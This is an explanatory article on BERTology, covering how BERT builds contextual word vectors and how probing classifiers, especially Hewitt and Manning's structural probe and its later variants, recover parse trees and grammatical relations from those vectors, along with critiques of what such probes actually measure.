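# BERTology: what probing revealed about linguistic structure in BERT's representations

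## What BERT computes and what a probe is

BERTology is the study of the inner workings of BERT, a neural network for language that Google published in October 2018. BERT turns a text into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, with one list for each word or piece of a word. Google's researchers used these vectors to beat earlier systems on eleven standard tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nobody had programmed any grammar into the network, and the numbers alone didn't show whether it had learned any. To find out, researchers trained small classifiers to identify grammatical features from the vectors, examined how the network uses other words when it computes each word's vector, and later deleted or altered parts of the vectors to see what changed. The main question in all this work is whether the model uses the information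 that researchers can read out of it.

Newer models overtook BERT long ago, but much of what researchers know about grammar inside transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and current chatbots, still comes from BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) collected over 3,000 results on the syntactic abilities of transformers. Of these, 30% concern BERT alone, and 58% concern BERT and its variants.

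### One sentence through the network

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text at once and returns one vector per token, each of which depends on the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described two sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large with 24 layers and 340 million. The sentence *The flightless bird hid its egg* can show what BERT-base computes.

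A tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones split, so *flightless* becomes *flight* and *##less*, where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. The program then adds a classification token, CLS, at the start of the text and a separator token, SEP, at the end. That makes nine tokens. Each starts out as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for which sentence it belongs to when the input is a pair. The sum has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. At this stage, the vector for *bird* would be the same in any other sentence with *bird* in the same position.

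The layers change that. The vector that a layer holds for a token is the token's hidden state, and every layer revises all the hidden states in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, and a head uses three learned matrices to compute from each hidden state a query, a key and a value, all vectors of 64 numbers. To update *its*, the head takes the dot product of the query for *its* with the key of every token, the token itself included, and turns the nine results into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

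a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √64) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √64)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all nine tokens. The head's output for *its* is the average of the nine value vectors under these weights. If *bird* has a weight of 0.8, the output consists mostly of what the head has taken from *bird*. Words to the right count as much as words to the left, so *egg* can inform *its* as well; OpenAI's GPT, a transformer of about the same size from the same year, allowed only words to the left. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and passes it through another learned matrix.

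The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. A small network expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768.

Neither step overwrites the hidden state. The layer adds the output of each step to the vector that went in, a shortcut that engineers call a residual connection, and a coordinate can therefore carry much the same value up through many layers. After each addition comes LayerNorm, which standardises the vector. If μ is the mean of the 768 numbers and σ their standard deviation, LayerNorm replaces the number x_i in coordinate *i* with

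γ_i (x_i − μ) / σ + β_i

where γ_i and β_i are learned weights, one pair for each coordinate. They do not depend on the token, so an unusually large γ or β stretches or shifts the same coordinate for every word in every text.

BERT's main training task is masked language modelling, or predicting words that the training program has hidden. Suppose the program replaces *egg* with a mask symbol. The nine vectors pass through the 12 layers, and an output layer turns the last hidden state at the masked position into a probability for each of the 30,000 word pieces. Training then adjusts the weights of the whole network to make *egg* more probable. Grammar helps with this task because if *its* were hidden instead, the choice between *its* and *their* would depend on whether the subject is singular. This gives some reason to expect grammatical information in the hidden states, but doesn't guarantee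 it.

Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each text for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with the mask symbol and 10% with a random word piece, and left the other 10% unchanged. They mixed the treatments because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. The mixture also means that any token might be one to predict, so the network has to keep an informative vector for every token, including visible words, which is useful to anyone who studies the model. In a secondary task, BERT used the last hidden state of CLS to predict whether the second of two sentences followed the first in the source text, which it did half the time. BERT is right in 97% to 98% of cases. The training text, 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, had no grammatical labels.

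### The grammar that researchers looked for

Researchers took their descriptions of grammar from linguistics. A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as noun (*bird*, *egg*), verb (*hid*) or adjective (*flightless*). A constituent is a group of words that functions as a unit. *The flightless bird* is a constituent because *it* can replace the whole group, but *bird hid* is not. Constituents can contain other constituents, as *hid its egg* contains *its egg*.

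A dependency tree describes the same structure through links between single words. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, so this six-word sentence has five links. The root is *hid*. *Bird* depends on it as its subject and *egg* as its object, *the* and *flightless* depend on *bird*, and *its* depends on *egg*. A treebank is a collection of sentences that human annotators have marked with such trees, of constituents or of dependencies. The usual one for English is the Penn Treebank, best known for its newspaper text.

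Two further notions concern meaning. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. The bird is the agent and the egg is the thing hidden, and both would keep their roles in *Its egg was hidden by the flightless bird*, where *egg* is the subject. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, as *its* and *the flightless bird* do.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from an encoder's hidden states. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights, runs human-labeled sentences through it, and stores each word's hidden state at one chosen layer along with the word's label. (A word split into two pieces, such as *flightless*, has two hidden states; a common solution is to keep only the first.) The researcher then trains the probe, often a single weight matrix, to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and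 tests it on sentences not used in training.

A toy probe that learns to separate nouns from verbs can be worked out by hand if each hidden state has two numbers instead of 768. The probe computes a score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b from the hidden state (h₁, h₂) and gives the word a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s) of being a noun, so a positive score means "noun" and a negative one means "verb". The training set is *bird*, *egg* and *hid* from the running sentence and *sang* from another.

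All weights start at zero, so every word has a probability of 0.5. Training pushes the weights towards the noun vectors and away from the verb vectors, in proportion to the error, which is 0.5 for each word. For the vectors in the table below, the push is 0.5 × [(2, 1) + (3, 0) − (0, 2) − (1, 3)] = (2, −2), and the push on b cancels out. A step of half that length gives w = (1, −1) and b = 0, so the score is h₁ − h₂. The last three rows of the table come from a new sentence, *The keeper saw the nest*.

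| Word | Hidden state | Human label | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird (training) | (2, 1) | noun | 1 | noun |
| egg (training) | (3, 0) | noun | 3 | noun |
| hid (training) | (0, 2) | verb | −2 | verb |
| sang (training) | (1, 3) | verb | −2 | verb |
| keeper (test) | (2.5, 0.5) | noun | 2 | noun |
| saw (test) | (1, 2) | verb | −1 | verb |
| nest (test) | (1, 1.5) | noun | −0.5 | verb (wrong) |

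The probe can get *saw* right, although the word can also name a tool, because the hidden state depends on the context. A vector that stayed the same in every sentence could not distinguish the two uses. The probe's accuracy on the test words is two out of three, the same as answering "noun" every time. A real probe for parts of speech works the same way, with a row of 768 weights for each class of word.

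Probing resembles an ordinary way of using BERT. Devlin and colleagues trained a tagger for names of people, places and organisations on BERT-base's hidden states without changing BERT's weights. It scored 96.1 out of 100, against 96.4 when they retrained the whole network for the task. Their tagger was a fairly large network meant to produce good tags, whereas researchers keep a probe small and use it to learn about the encoder.

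Researchers wanted to conclude from a probe's high accuracy on new sentences that the encoder had learned the property and represents it in its hidden states. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) state in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* that high accuracy indicates that the network does compute the information. Others dispute this inference because a probe may learn the task from its labels. Belinkov (2021) also objects in *Probing Classifiers* that a correlation between vectors and labels doesn't show whether the model uses the information in its own predictions. Information that a probe can recover is more cautiously called *decodable*, which doesn't imply that the model uses it.

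### Where the method and the name came from

Probing is older than BERT. Belinkov traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors, which are the same in every context. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether classifiers could recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector for the whole sentence. One of its results shows that decoding a property from a vector can mean little. A classifier given only the average of a sentence's word vectors picked the right one of eight length ranges 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common range. Averaging doesn't count words, but averages over more vectors tend to lie closer to zero, so the size of the vector indicates the sentence's length.

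In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained a model, froze it to extract vectors, and trained a classifier on those vectors, a procedure later used in BERT studies. Their models were translation systems made of LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word. Parts of speech were easier to recover from the first layer than from the second, even though adding the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher ones focus more on meaning, an early use of probe scores to infer that layers have different roles.

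The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks on bracketed arithmetic such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) and tested two hypotheses about how the best one got its answers. After reading the 3, a network that solves each bracket separately should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Linear classifiers recovered the running total with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and true values, against 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. This design is stronger than a single accuracy figure because it tests each hypothesis against an alternative.

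Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, assembled ten "probing tasks" for sentence vectors, including the depth of the constituent tree and the sequence of its topmost constituents (for the running sentence, a noun phrase and a verb phrase). To limit shortcuts in the verb tense task, they let no target verb form occur in both the training and the test sentences. But the target tense was also the majority tense of the sentence in 95.2% of test cases, so a classifier could do well without locating the main verb. The labels came from an automatic parser, and only 84% of the tree-depth labels were correct when checked by hand.

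Other researchers tested models' behaviour instead of examining their vectors. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) examined subject-verb agreement in phrases such as *The eggs near the bird are*, where the verb must match *eggs* and not the nearer noun. LSTMs trained directly to predict the verb's number captured a fair amount of structure, but networks trained only to predict words made far more errors. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training on word prediction was insufficient for learning such dependencies.

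Word prediction at a larger scale soon produced much better vectors. In February 2018, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which improved the best results on every task tested. ELMo builds a vector for each word in its context from all the layers of a language model that joins two separate networks, one running left to right and the other right to left. BERT, released eight months later, used context from both sides in every layer, and its 12 or 24 layers gave researchers far more to probe.

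The word "BERTology" seems to have spread in 2019. *BERTology*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers software library, describes a growing field that "some call" by that name and gives three papers from May and June 2019 as examples. The library's developers also added features that let researchers access a model's inner representations. In April 2020, *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* still said the name was "sometimes" used, and cited the survey that has it in its title.

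*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed over 150 studies. It covers what BERT has learned about syntax, meaning and the world, where in the network this knowledge may lie, how researchers have changed the training, and how far the model can be shrunk. The evidence on syntax was mixed. Researchers had recovered syntactic trees from the hidden states, and BERT's predictions for masked words respected subject–verb agreement. But in another experiment, shuffling the words or removing subjects and objects did not change its predictions. Rogers and colleagues suggested that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because extra training on parsing had made little difference to performance on other tasks. Most of the studies they reviewed had tested what knowledge BERT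 has, and far fewer had tried to find out which knowledge it uses to make predictions.

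## Recovering parse trees from distances between word vectors

Early probes predicted one property at a time, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a sentence. A dependency tree is harder to test for because it connects all the words of a sentence. Hewitt and Manning looked for whole trees in the hidden states of ELMo and BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). They hypothesized that a network could store a tree as distances between word vectors, with linked words close together and other words further apart.

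### From a tree to distances and back

In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. A complete table of these distances is enough to redraw the tree, except for the direction and type of each link, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

Hidden states also hold information about meaning, position and much else, so the raw distances between them are unlikely to match a tree. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that the distances do match after a linear transformation, and that one transformation works for every sentence. Their structural probe is this transformation, a matrix B with k rows and m columns. Here m is the size of the hidden state, and the researcher chooses k. The squared distance between words *i* and *j* after the transformation is

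d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In words: subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by B, then square the k resulting numbers and add them up.

To find B, Hewitt and Manning took sentences from a treebank and minimised

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where d_T is the distance in the treebank's tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence *s*. The inner sum covers all pairs of words. A 40-word sentence has 16 times as many pairs as a 10-word one, and dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the training.

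For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts the distance between each pair of words, giving fractional values such as 1.3 or 2.2. Hewitt and Manning converted these distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes Prim's algorithm, which builds this tree by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it. The probe's main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the treebank's links that the tree contains.

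### A worked example

In *The dogs near the barn bark*, the word *barn* is next to *bark*, but the subject of *bark* is *dogs*. Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, *dogs* depends on *bark* and *barn* depends on *dogs*, so *dogs* is one link away from *bark* and *barn* is two.

Suppose that B maps the hidden states of these four words to points in three dimensions, with *bark* at (0, 0, 0), *dogs* at (1, 0, 0), *barn* at (1, 1, 0) and *The* at (1, 0, 1). The squared distance between *bark* and *barn* is then 1² + 1² + 0² = 2, as in the tree. The other five pairs match too:

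| Pair | Steps apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bark, dogs | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bark, barn | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| bark, The | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| dogs, barn | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, The | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| barn, The | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

Starting from *bark*, Prim's algorithm first adds *dogs*, the only word at distance 1. It then links *barn* and *The* to *dogs*, which completes the correct tree for these four words. The remaining words, *near* and the second *the*, depend on *barn*. Each would have to be placed one step from *barn* along a new dimension of its own.

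A real probe's distances are never this clean. If the squared distance between *bark* and *barn* were 0.9 and that between *bark* and *dogs* were 1.3, with the other distances unchanged, the algorithm would link *bark* to *barn* and *barn* to *dogs*. The tree would contain two of the three true links, for a UUAS of 67%.

### Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe worked consistently better with squared distances than with ordinary ones, but did not establish why. Taking square roots after training doesn't change which pairs are closer, so it gives the same tree. The choice matters during training because training fits the probe to the exact distances in the parse tree.

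Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. The four words of the example show why ordinary distance fails. In the tree, *bark*, *barn* and *The* are each one link from *dogs* and two links from each other. If ordinary distances matched, *bark* and *barn* would each be at distance 1 from *dogs* and at distance 2 from each other, so *dogs* would have to lie midway on the straight line between them. The same holds for *bark* and *The*. But then *barn* and *The* would both lie at the point directly opposite *bark*, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2. Adding dimensions doesn't help, and the only trees that ordinary distance can represent exactly are simple chains.

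The words of any tree can be placed in space so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Coenen and colleagues proved this by putting the root at the origin and each other word one unit from the word it depends on, in a direction perpendicular to all those already used. A path of m links is then m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. They also proved that if the distance is raised to any power below 2 instead, some trees can't be represented this way. Powers above 2 always work, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

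The steps can be random, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Placing each word one random step from the word above it in the tree therefore gives nearly the right distances. Attention could in principle produce this arrangement by adding information from one word's vector to the vectors of the words that depend on it. But the theorem doesn't show that BERT does this, and BERT's geometry is less regular. Coenen and colleagues applied a structural probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the average squared length of each type of link, which should be 1. It ranged from about 1.2 for some types, including adverbial clauses, to 2.5 for others, including the auxiliary verbs of passives. They suggested that these differences are systematic, and that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency trees lack.

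### Reading depth from the length of a vector

Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, with its own matrix B, to predict a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The predicted depth is the squared length of the transformed vector, (Bh_i)ᵀ(Bh_i), and training minimises its difference from the true depth. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. In any linked pair, the word with the greater predicted depth is taken to depend on the other.

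The coordinates in the example also happen to satisfy this condition. *Bark* has a squared length of 0 and is the root, *dogs* has 1, and *barn* and *The* both have 2. In general, one matrix is not guaranteed to serve both purposes, because shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes their lengths but not the distances between them.

### The Penn Treebank experiment

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, using trees in the older Stanford Dependencies scheme. In that scheme, *barn* depends on *near*, which depends on *dogs*, so *barn* is three links from *bark* instead of two. Linguists disagree about such cases. Hewitt and Manning saw an advantage in using distances, because a model's tree could differ from the annotators' tree in these cases and still have roughly the same overall structure.

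For comparison, they chose baselines that contain information useful to a parser but could not parse on their own. The simplest links every word to the next one in a left-to-right chain, which any model that encodes word order should match. The second, ELMo0, uses ELMo's input vectors, which depend on a word's spelling but not on its context or position, so the probe should find no trees in them. Decay0 adds context without learning by replacing each word's vector with a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence, where the weight halves with every word of distance. Proj0 passes the ELMo0 vectors through a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, with random weights. It has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but no training, and earlier work had found such random networks surprisingly hard to beat.

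UUAS depends mostly on which words are closest, so Hewitt and Manning also measured how well the predicted distances ranked all pairs of words, including distant ones. The table gives this as a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering, along with a rank correlation for depth.

| Source of the vectors | UUAS | Roots found | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
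| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The most informative comparison is between Proj0 and ELMo's first layer. Both use the same kind of network and the same probe, so the 17.2-point gap comes from what ELMo learned in training. The gap also shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any vectors that contain words and context. Hewitt and Manning found that Proj0's trees were mostly left-to-right chains with simple deviations.

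The chain's score means that almost half of the links in the treebank join neighbouring words, so a middling UUAS is easy to reach. This is not enough to explain BERT-large's score of 82.5, because even if its probe found every link between neighbours, it must also have found at least 65% of the longer ones. However, later tests showed that the probe also responds to information other than syntax, including how close two words are in the sentence.

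ELMo0's results also show why the two probes need separate baselines. Its trees are far worse than the chain, but it finds the root in over half of the sentences. A likely reason is that the root is usually a verb, and a word's spelling often shows that it is one. A depth probe therefore has a much higher baseline than a distance probe, and a root accuracy of 90.1% is less impressive than a comparison with the chain's 2.9% suggests.

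Hewitt and Manning expected a larger neural network trained on the same hidden states to parse more accurately, but they wanted to test one strict claim about how the encoder stores syntax.

The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, applies the probe to four sentences like the one about the barn, each with one more plural noun between a singular subject and its verb. With BERT-large, the subject and verb stayed close in all four, although the trees contained other errors, such as linking *the* to a verb. The result was largely the same when the verb was wrongly plural, so BERT may not simply be matching the verb to a noun with the same number, though four examples are too few to settle this.

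### How many dimensions the trees need

The number of rows in B limits the probe's rank, which is the number of dimensions it can use. Hewitt and Manning trained probes of different ranks on ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, and found that UUAS stopped improving at a rank of 64 or 128. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so the probe needs only about a tenth as many. Each dimension the probe uses combines many coordinates of the hidden state, and together these dimensions form what later papers call a syntactic subspace.

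The low rank fits the idea that syntax is one of many things an encoder has to represent. It also makes the result more convincing, because a smaller probe has less capacity to memorise. For BERT-large, a probe with 64 rows has about 65,000 weights, compared with more than a million for a full matrix. It is still large enough for ordinary sentences, since Coenen and colleagues' construction can represent a tree of up to 65 words exactly in 64 dimensions.

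Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity" that probes for all three models needed about the same rank, but they gave no explanation. Researchers still use a rank of 64. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this rank on BERT-base and four other transformers. One was GPT-2, which uses only the words to the left of each token as context. Its probe still reached a UUAS of 77.6 on the Penn Treebank's development sentences.

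### A subspace shared between languages

Google also released a multilingual BERT, which is the size of BERT-base and was trained on text in 104 languages. Its training did not require it to represent the grammar of different languages in the same way. To test whether it did, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on its hidden states in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian.

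Probes trained and tested in the same language averaged a UUAS of 76.8, ranging from 66.3 for Chinese to 83.7 for Czech. The left-to-right chain averaged 47.9. A copy of the model whose layers had random weights averaged 52.9; the original experiment had no such untrained BERT baseline. The middle layers, 7 or 8, again worked best, and raising the probe's rank above about 64 or 128 again brought no further gains.

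Chi and colleagues then tested each probe on languages it had not seen. A probe trained on the other ten languages scored 70.4 on average, achieving 70% of the improvement over the baselines that a probe trained on the language itself achieves. Much of what the probe uses must therefore be shared across languages. The sharing is uneven, and for Chinese, the probe trained on the other languages beat the chain baseline by only 7 points. Probes also tended to transfer better between languages whose subspaces lay at smaller angles to each other.

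French has adjectives on both sides of the noun, so Chi and colleagues used it to test whether probes relied on word order, for example by linking an adjective to the noun after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first recovered 84% of the French links with the adjective before the noun and 86% of those with the adjective after it, so they evidently didn't depend on the order in their training languages.

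Chi and colleagues also examined whether the transformed vectors distinguish types of grammatical link, which the probe could not have memorised because it was trained only on distances. For each link, they subtracted the transformed vector of the dependent word from that of the word it depends on, and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The points formed clusters that largely matched the types of link in Universal Dependencies, such as subject, object and adjective, and links of the same type from different languages clustered together. Some clusters differed from the linguists' categories. For example, adjectives before the noun formed a separate group from those after it, and definite articles were separate from indefinite ones. This evidence is weaker than the transfer scores because the researchers judged the clusters by eye. They used t-SNE, a plotting method that tends to emphasise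 local groups, and a simpler linear projection to two dimensions showed no clear pattern.

### Splitting the probe, and bending it

Many different matrices give the same distances, because rotating all the transformed points together doesn't change the distances between them. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) uses this fact to make the probe easier to interpret. Any matrix B can be written as U D Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and D only stretches or shrinks each axis. U is applied last, so it doesn't affect the distances and can be dropped. The probe then rotates the hidden state by Vᵀ and multiplies each axis by its own scaling weight. An axis with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the distances.

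On BERT-large and a treebank of English web text, this orthogonal probe reached a UUAS of 82.47, against 82.29 for the original. It was also slightly worse at fitting random trees, which is desirable because random trees can only be memorised. Its predicted depths for these trees had a correlation of 0.14 with the assigned depths, against 0.21 for the original probe.

The main benefit is that several probes can share one rotation and differ only in their scaling weights, so researchers can compare the axes they use. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for syntax, for word order and for WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning in a hierarchy (a dog is a kind of animal). At layer 16, the probe for distances in the dependency tree used 126 axes and the one for distances in WordNet used 131, with none in common. Coenen and colleagues had conjectured that BERT keeps syntax and meaning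 in separate subspaces, and this result supports the conjecture for these two kinds of structure. The distance probes for syntax and word order shared 23 axes, perhaps because a word's position often indicates what it depends on. Training the probes for all the tasks together lowered UUAS to 79.03.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) tests the assumption that the probe's transformation should be linear. Of the non-linear versions it compares, only the one using a radial basis function improved on the linear probe in every language. This function measures similarity and falls off exponentially with distance, so it distinguishes mainly between nearby word vectors. BERT's attention weights also depend on an exponential, and the paper shows that the two formulas are roughly equivalent up to a multiplying factor. It suggests that BERT stores syntax in a form that its attention heads could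 use to find related words. This is one of the few arguments from probing that bear on whether BERT uses the syntax it encodes, but it rests on a similarity between formulas, and the paper doesn't show that any head finds related words this way.

### Adding direction and type through angles

A structural probe represents *The cat chases the mouse* and *The mouse chases the cat* in the same way, as a verb with two nouns nearby, without distinguishing subject from object. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that angles encode this difference. In their polar probe, the distance between two transformed word vectors still shows whether the words are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of link. Reversing the direction swaps the roles of the two words.

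The polar probe is again a single matrix B, but its training adds a second term to the loss. For a link between words *i* and *j*, let s = h_i − h_j. For every two links s and s′ in the training data, the new term is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if not. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so training pulls all subject links towards one direction and all object links towards another at a right angle to it. Averaging the links of each type gives a prototype for that type. To label a new link, the probe picks the prototype closest to its line, and the sign of the cosine shows which word depends on which.

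No probe can meet both goals exactly. In *The dogs near the barn bark*, both articles are linked to their nouns in the same way, so a perfect angular code would place *The* one step from *dogs* and *the* one step from *barn* in the same direction. The articles would then be as far apart as the nouns, at a squared distance of 1, although the articles are three links apart in the tree. In practice the conflict has little effect on accuracy, as the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS on Llama 2, a decoder model from Meta.

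Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well angles separate the types of link by comparing pairs of links. With the polar probe, two links of the same type had a higher cosine than two of different types 95% of the time. The figure was 74% with the structural probe, 80% with no transformation, and 50% (chance) with a polar probe trained on a network with random weights. The 80% result shows that some of this information can be found without a probe. Nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so the direction from a verb to a noun partly indicates the type of link.

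A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets both words, the direction and the type right. On this score, BERT-large reached 70.2 at layer 16, while two much larger decoders, Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, reached 62.9 and 60.6. On Llama 2, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the probe worked best with 128 dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested sentence pairs such as *The book fascinates my teacher* and *The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher*. In a two-dimensional plot, the words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement with and without the inserted clause.

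All these results concern what a probe can recover. Chi and colleagues wrote that their methods could not show whether the syntactic subspace affects the model's decisions, and Vigneaux and colleagues still called this unproven in 2026. The closest test so far concerns meaning instead of syntax. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) trained polar probes on Llama 3.1 with descriptions of family trees, object layouts and other sets of relations. Adding a probe's prototype direction to a hidden state while the model answered questions about the relations changed the probability of the correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. The direction therefore has some effect on that model's output, but showing the same for dependency trees in BERT would require a similar intervention.

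## What the tree-finding probe responds to besides syntax

Hewitt and Manning took their results as evidence that BERT's vector geometry contains entire parse trees. High scores support this claim only if the probe responds to syntax and not to something that usually comes with it. In *The dogs near the barn bark*, for example, a probe could link *dogs* to *bark* without any syntax, because dogs bark and barns don't. It could also find many links by favouring nearby words. From 2020 to 2025, researchers checked for such effects by changing how the probe learns, replacing the words in its test sentences, and writing sentences in which the noun nearest the verb is not its subject.

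### The same matrix, trained as a parser

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues kept the structural probe's matrix and distance formula but trained the matrix with the structured perceptron, a standard method from dependency parsing. For each training sentence, the program finds the minimum spanning tree under the current distances. The loss is the total distance along the links of the treebank's tree minus the total along the links of the minimum spanning tree. It is zero when the two trees match and positive otherwise.

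Unlike the structural probe, which is trained to get every distance right, the parser only has to bring linked words close enough together for the true tree to be the shortest. In the barn example, the faulty distances put *bark* 0.9 from *barn* and 1.3 from *dogs*, and *dogs* 1 from both *barn* and *The*. The three true links add up to 3.3 and the links of the minimum spanning tree to 2.9, so the parser's loss is 0.4. Moving *barn* to a distance of 1.4 from *bark* would make the true tree the shortest, and the loss would drop to zero. The structural probe would still have an error, because *bark* and *barn* are two links apart and their distance should be 2.

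Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT, in English and eight other languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Japanese and Tamil. The parser scored higher on UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. Replacing BERT-base with BERT-large had raised UUAS by only 2.7 points in the original experiment, so the choice of training loss can evidently affect the score more than the choice of model. The gap might differ in the middle layers, where structural probes usually work best.

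The rank correlation between predicted and true distances gave the opposite result, with the structural probe ahead in all nine languages. To see why, Hall Maudslay and colleagues built a tree from each model's distances and recalculated the distances by counting the links between words in that tree. The average difference in correlation then shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour. The parser's raw distances had poorly predicted how far apart distant words were, but its trees captured this about as well as the structural probe's trees did.

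Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred UUAS for scoring probes, a metric that parsing researchers have long used and understand well. They argued that anyone who proposes a new metric should show why it matters. One way is to show that it predicts how well a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that scores from syntactic probes do not explain this ability.

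When reviewers suggested a more parser-like probe, Hewitt and Manning replied that they were testing an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the distances between all pairs of words are a global property of the vector space. This is a fair defence, because such a probe tests a weaker claim. But UUAS is a poor measure of the strict claim, since a model can find every link while getting many of the distances wrong. The structural probe's UUAS also often understates how many links BERT's hidden states reveal.

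A reviewer of the parser comparison objected that a method trained to produce trees can't show that the trees were already in BERT's representations. Hall Maudslay and colleagues agreed, but said the objection also applies to the structural probe, which learns from the same trees converted into tables of distances.

### Sentences with invented words

Noam Chomsky's sentence *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* shows that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied this idea to probes in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021). They argued that a probe tested only on ordinary text can use the meanings of words to guess which ones belong together, and that no earlier probing study had rigorously ruled this out.

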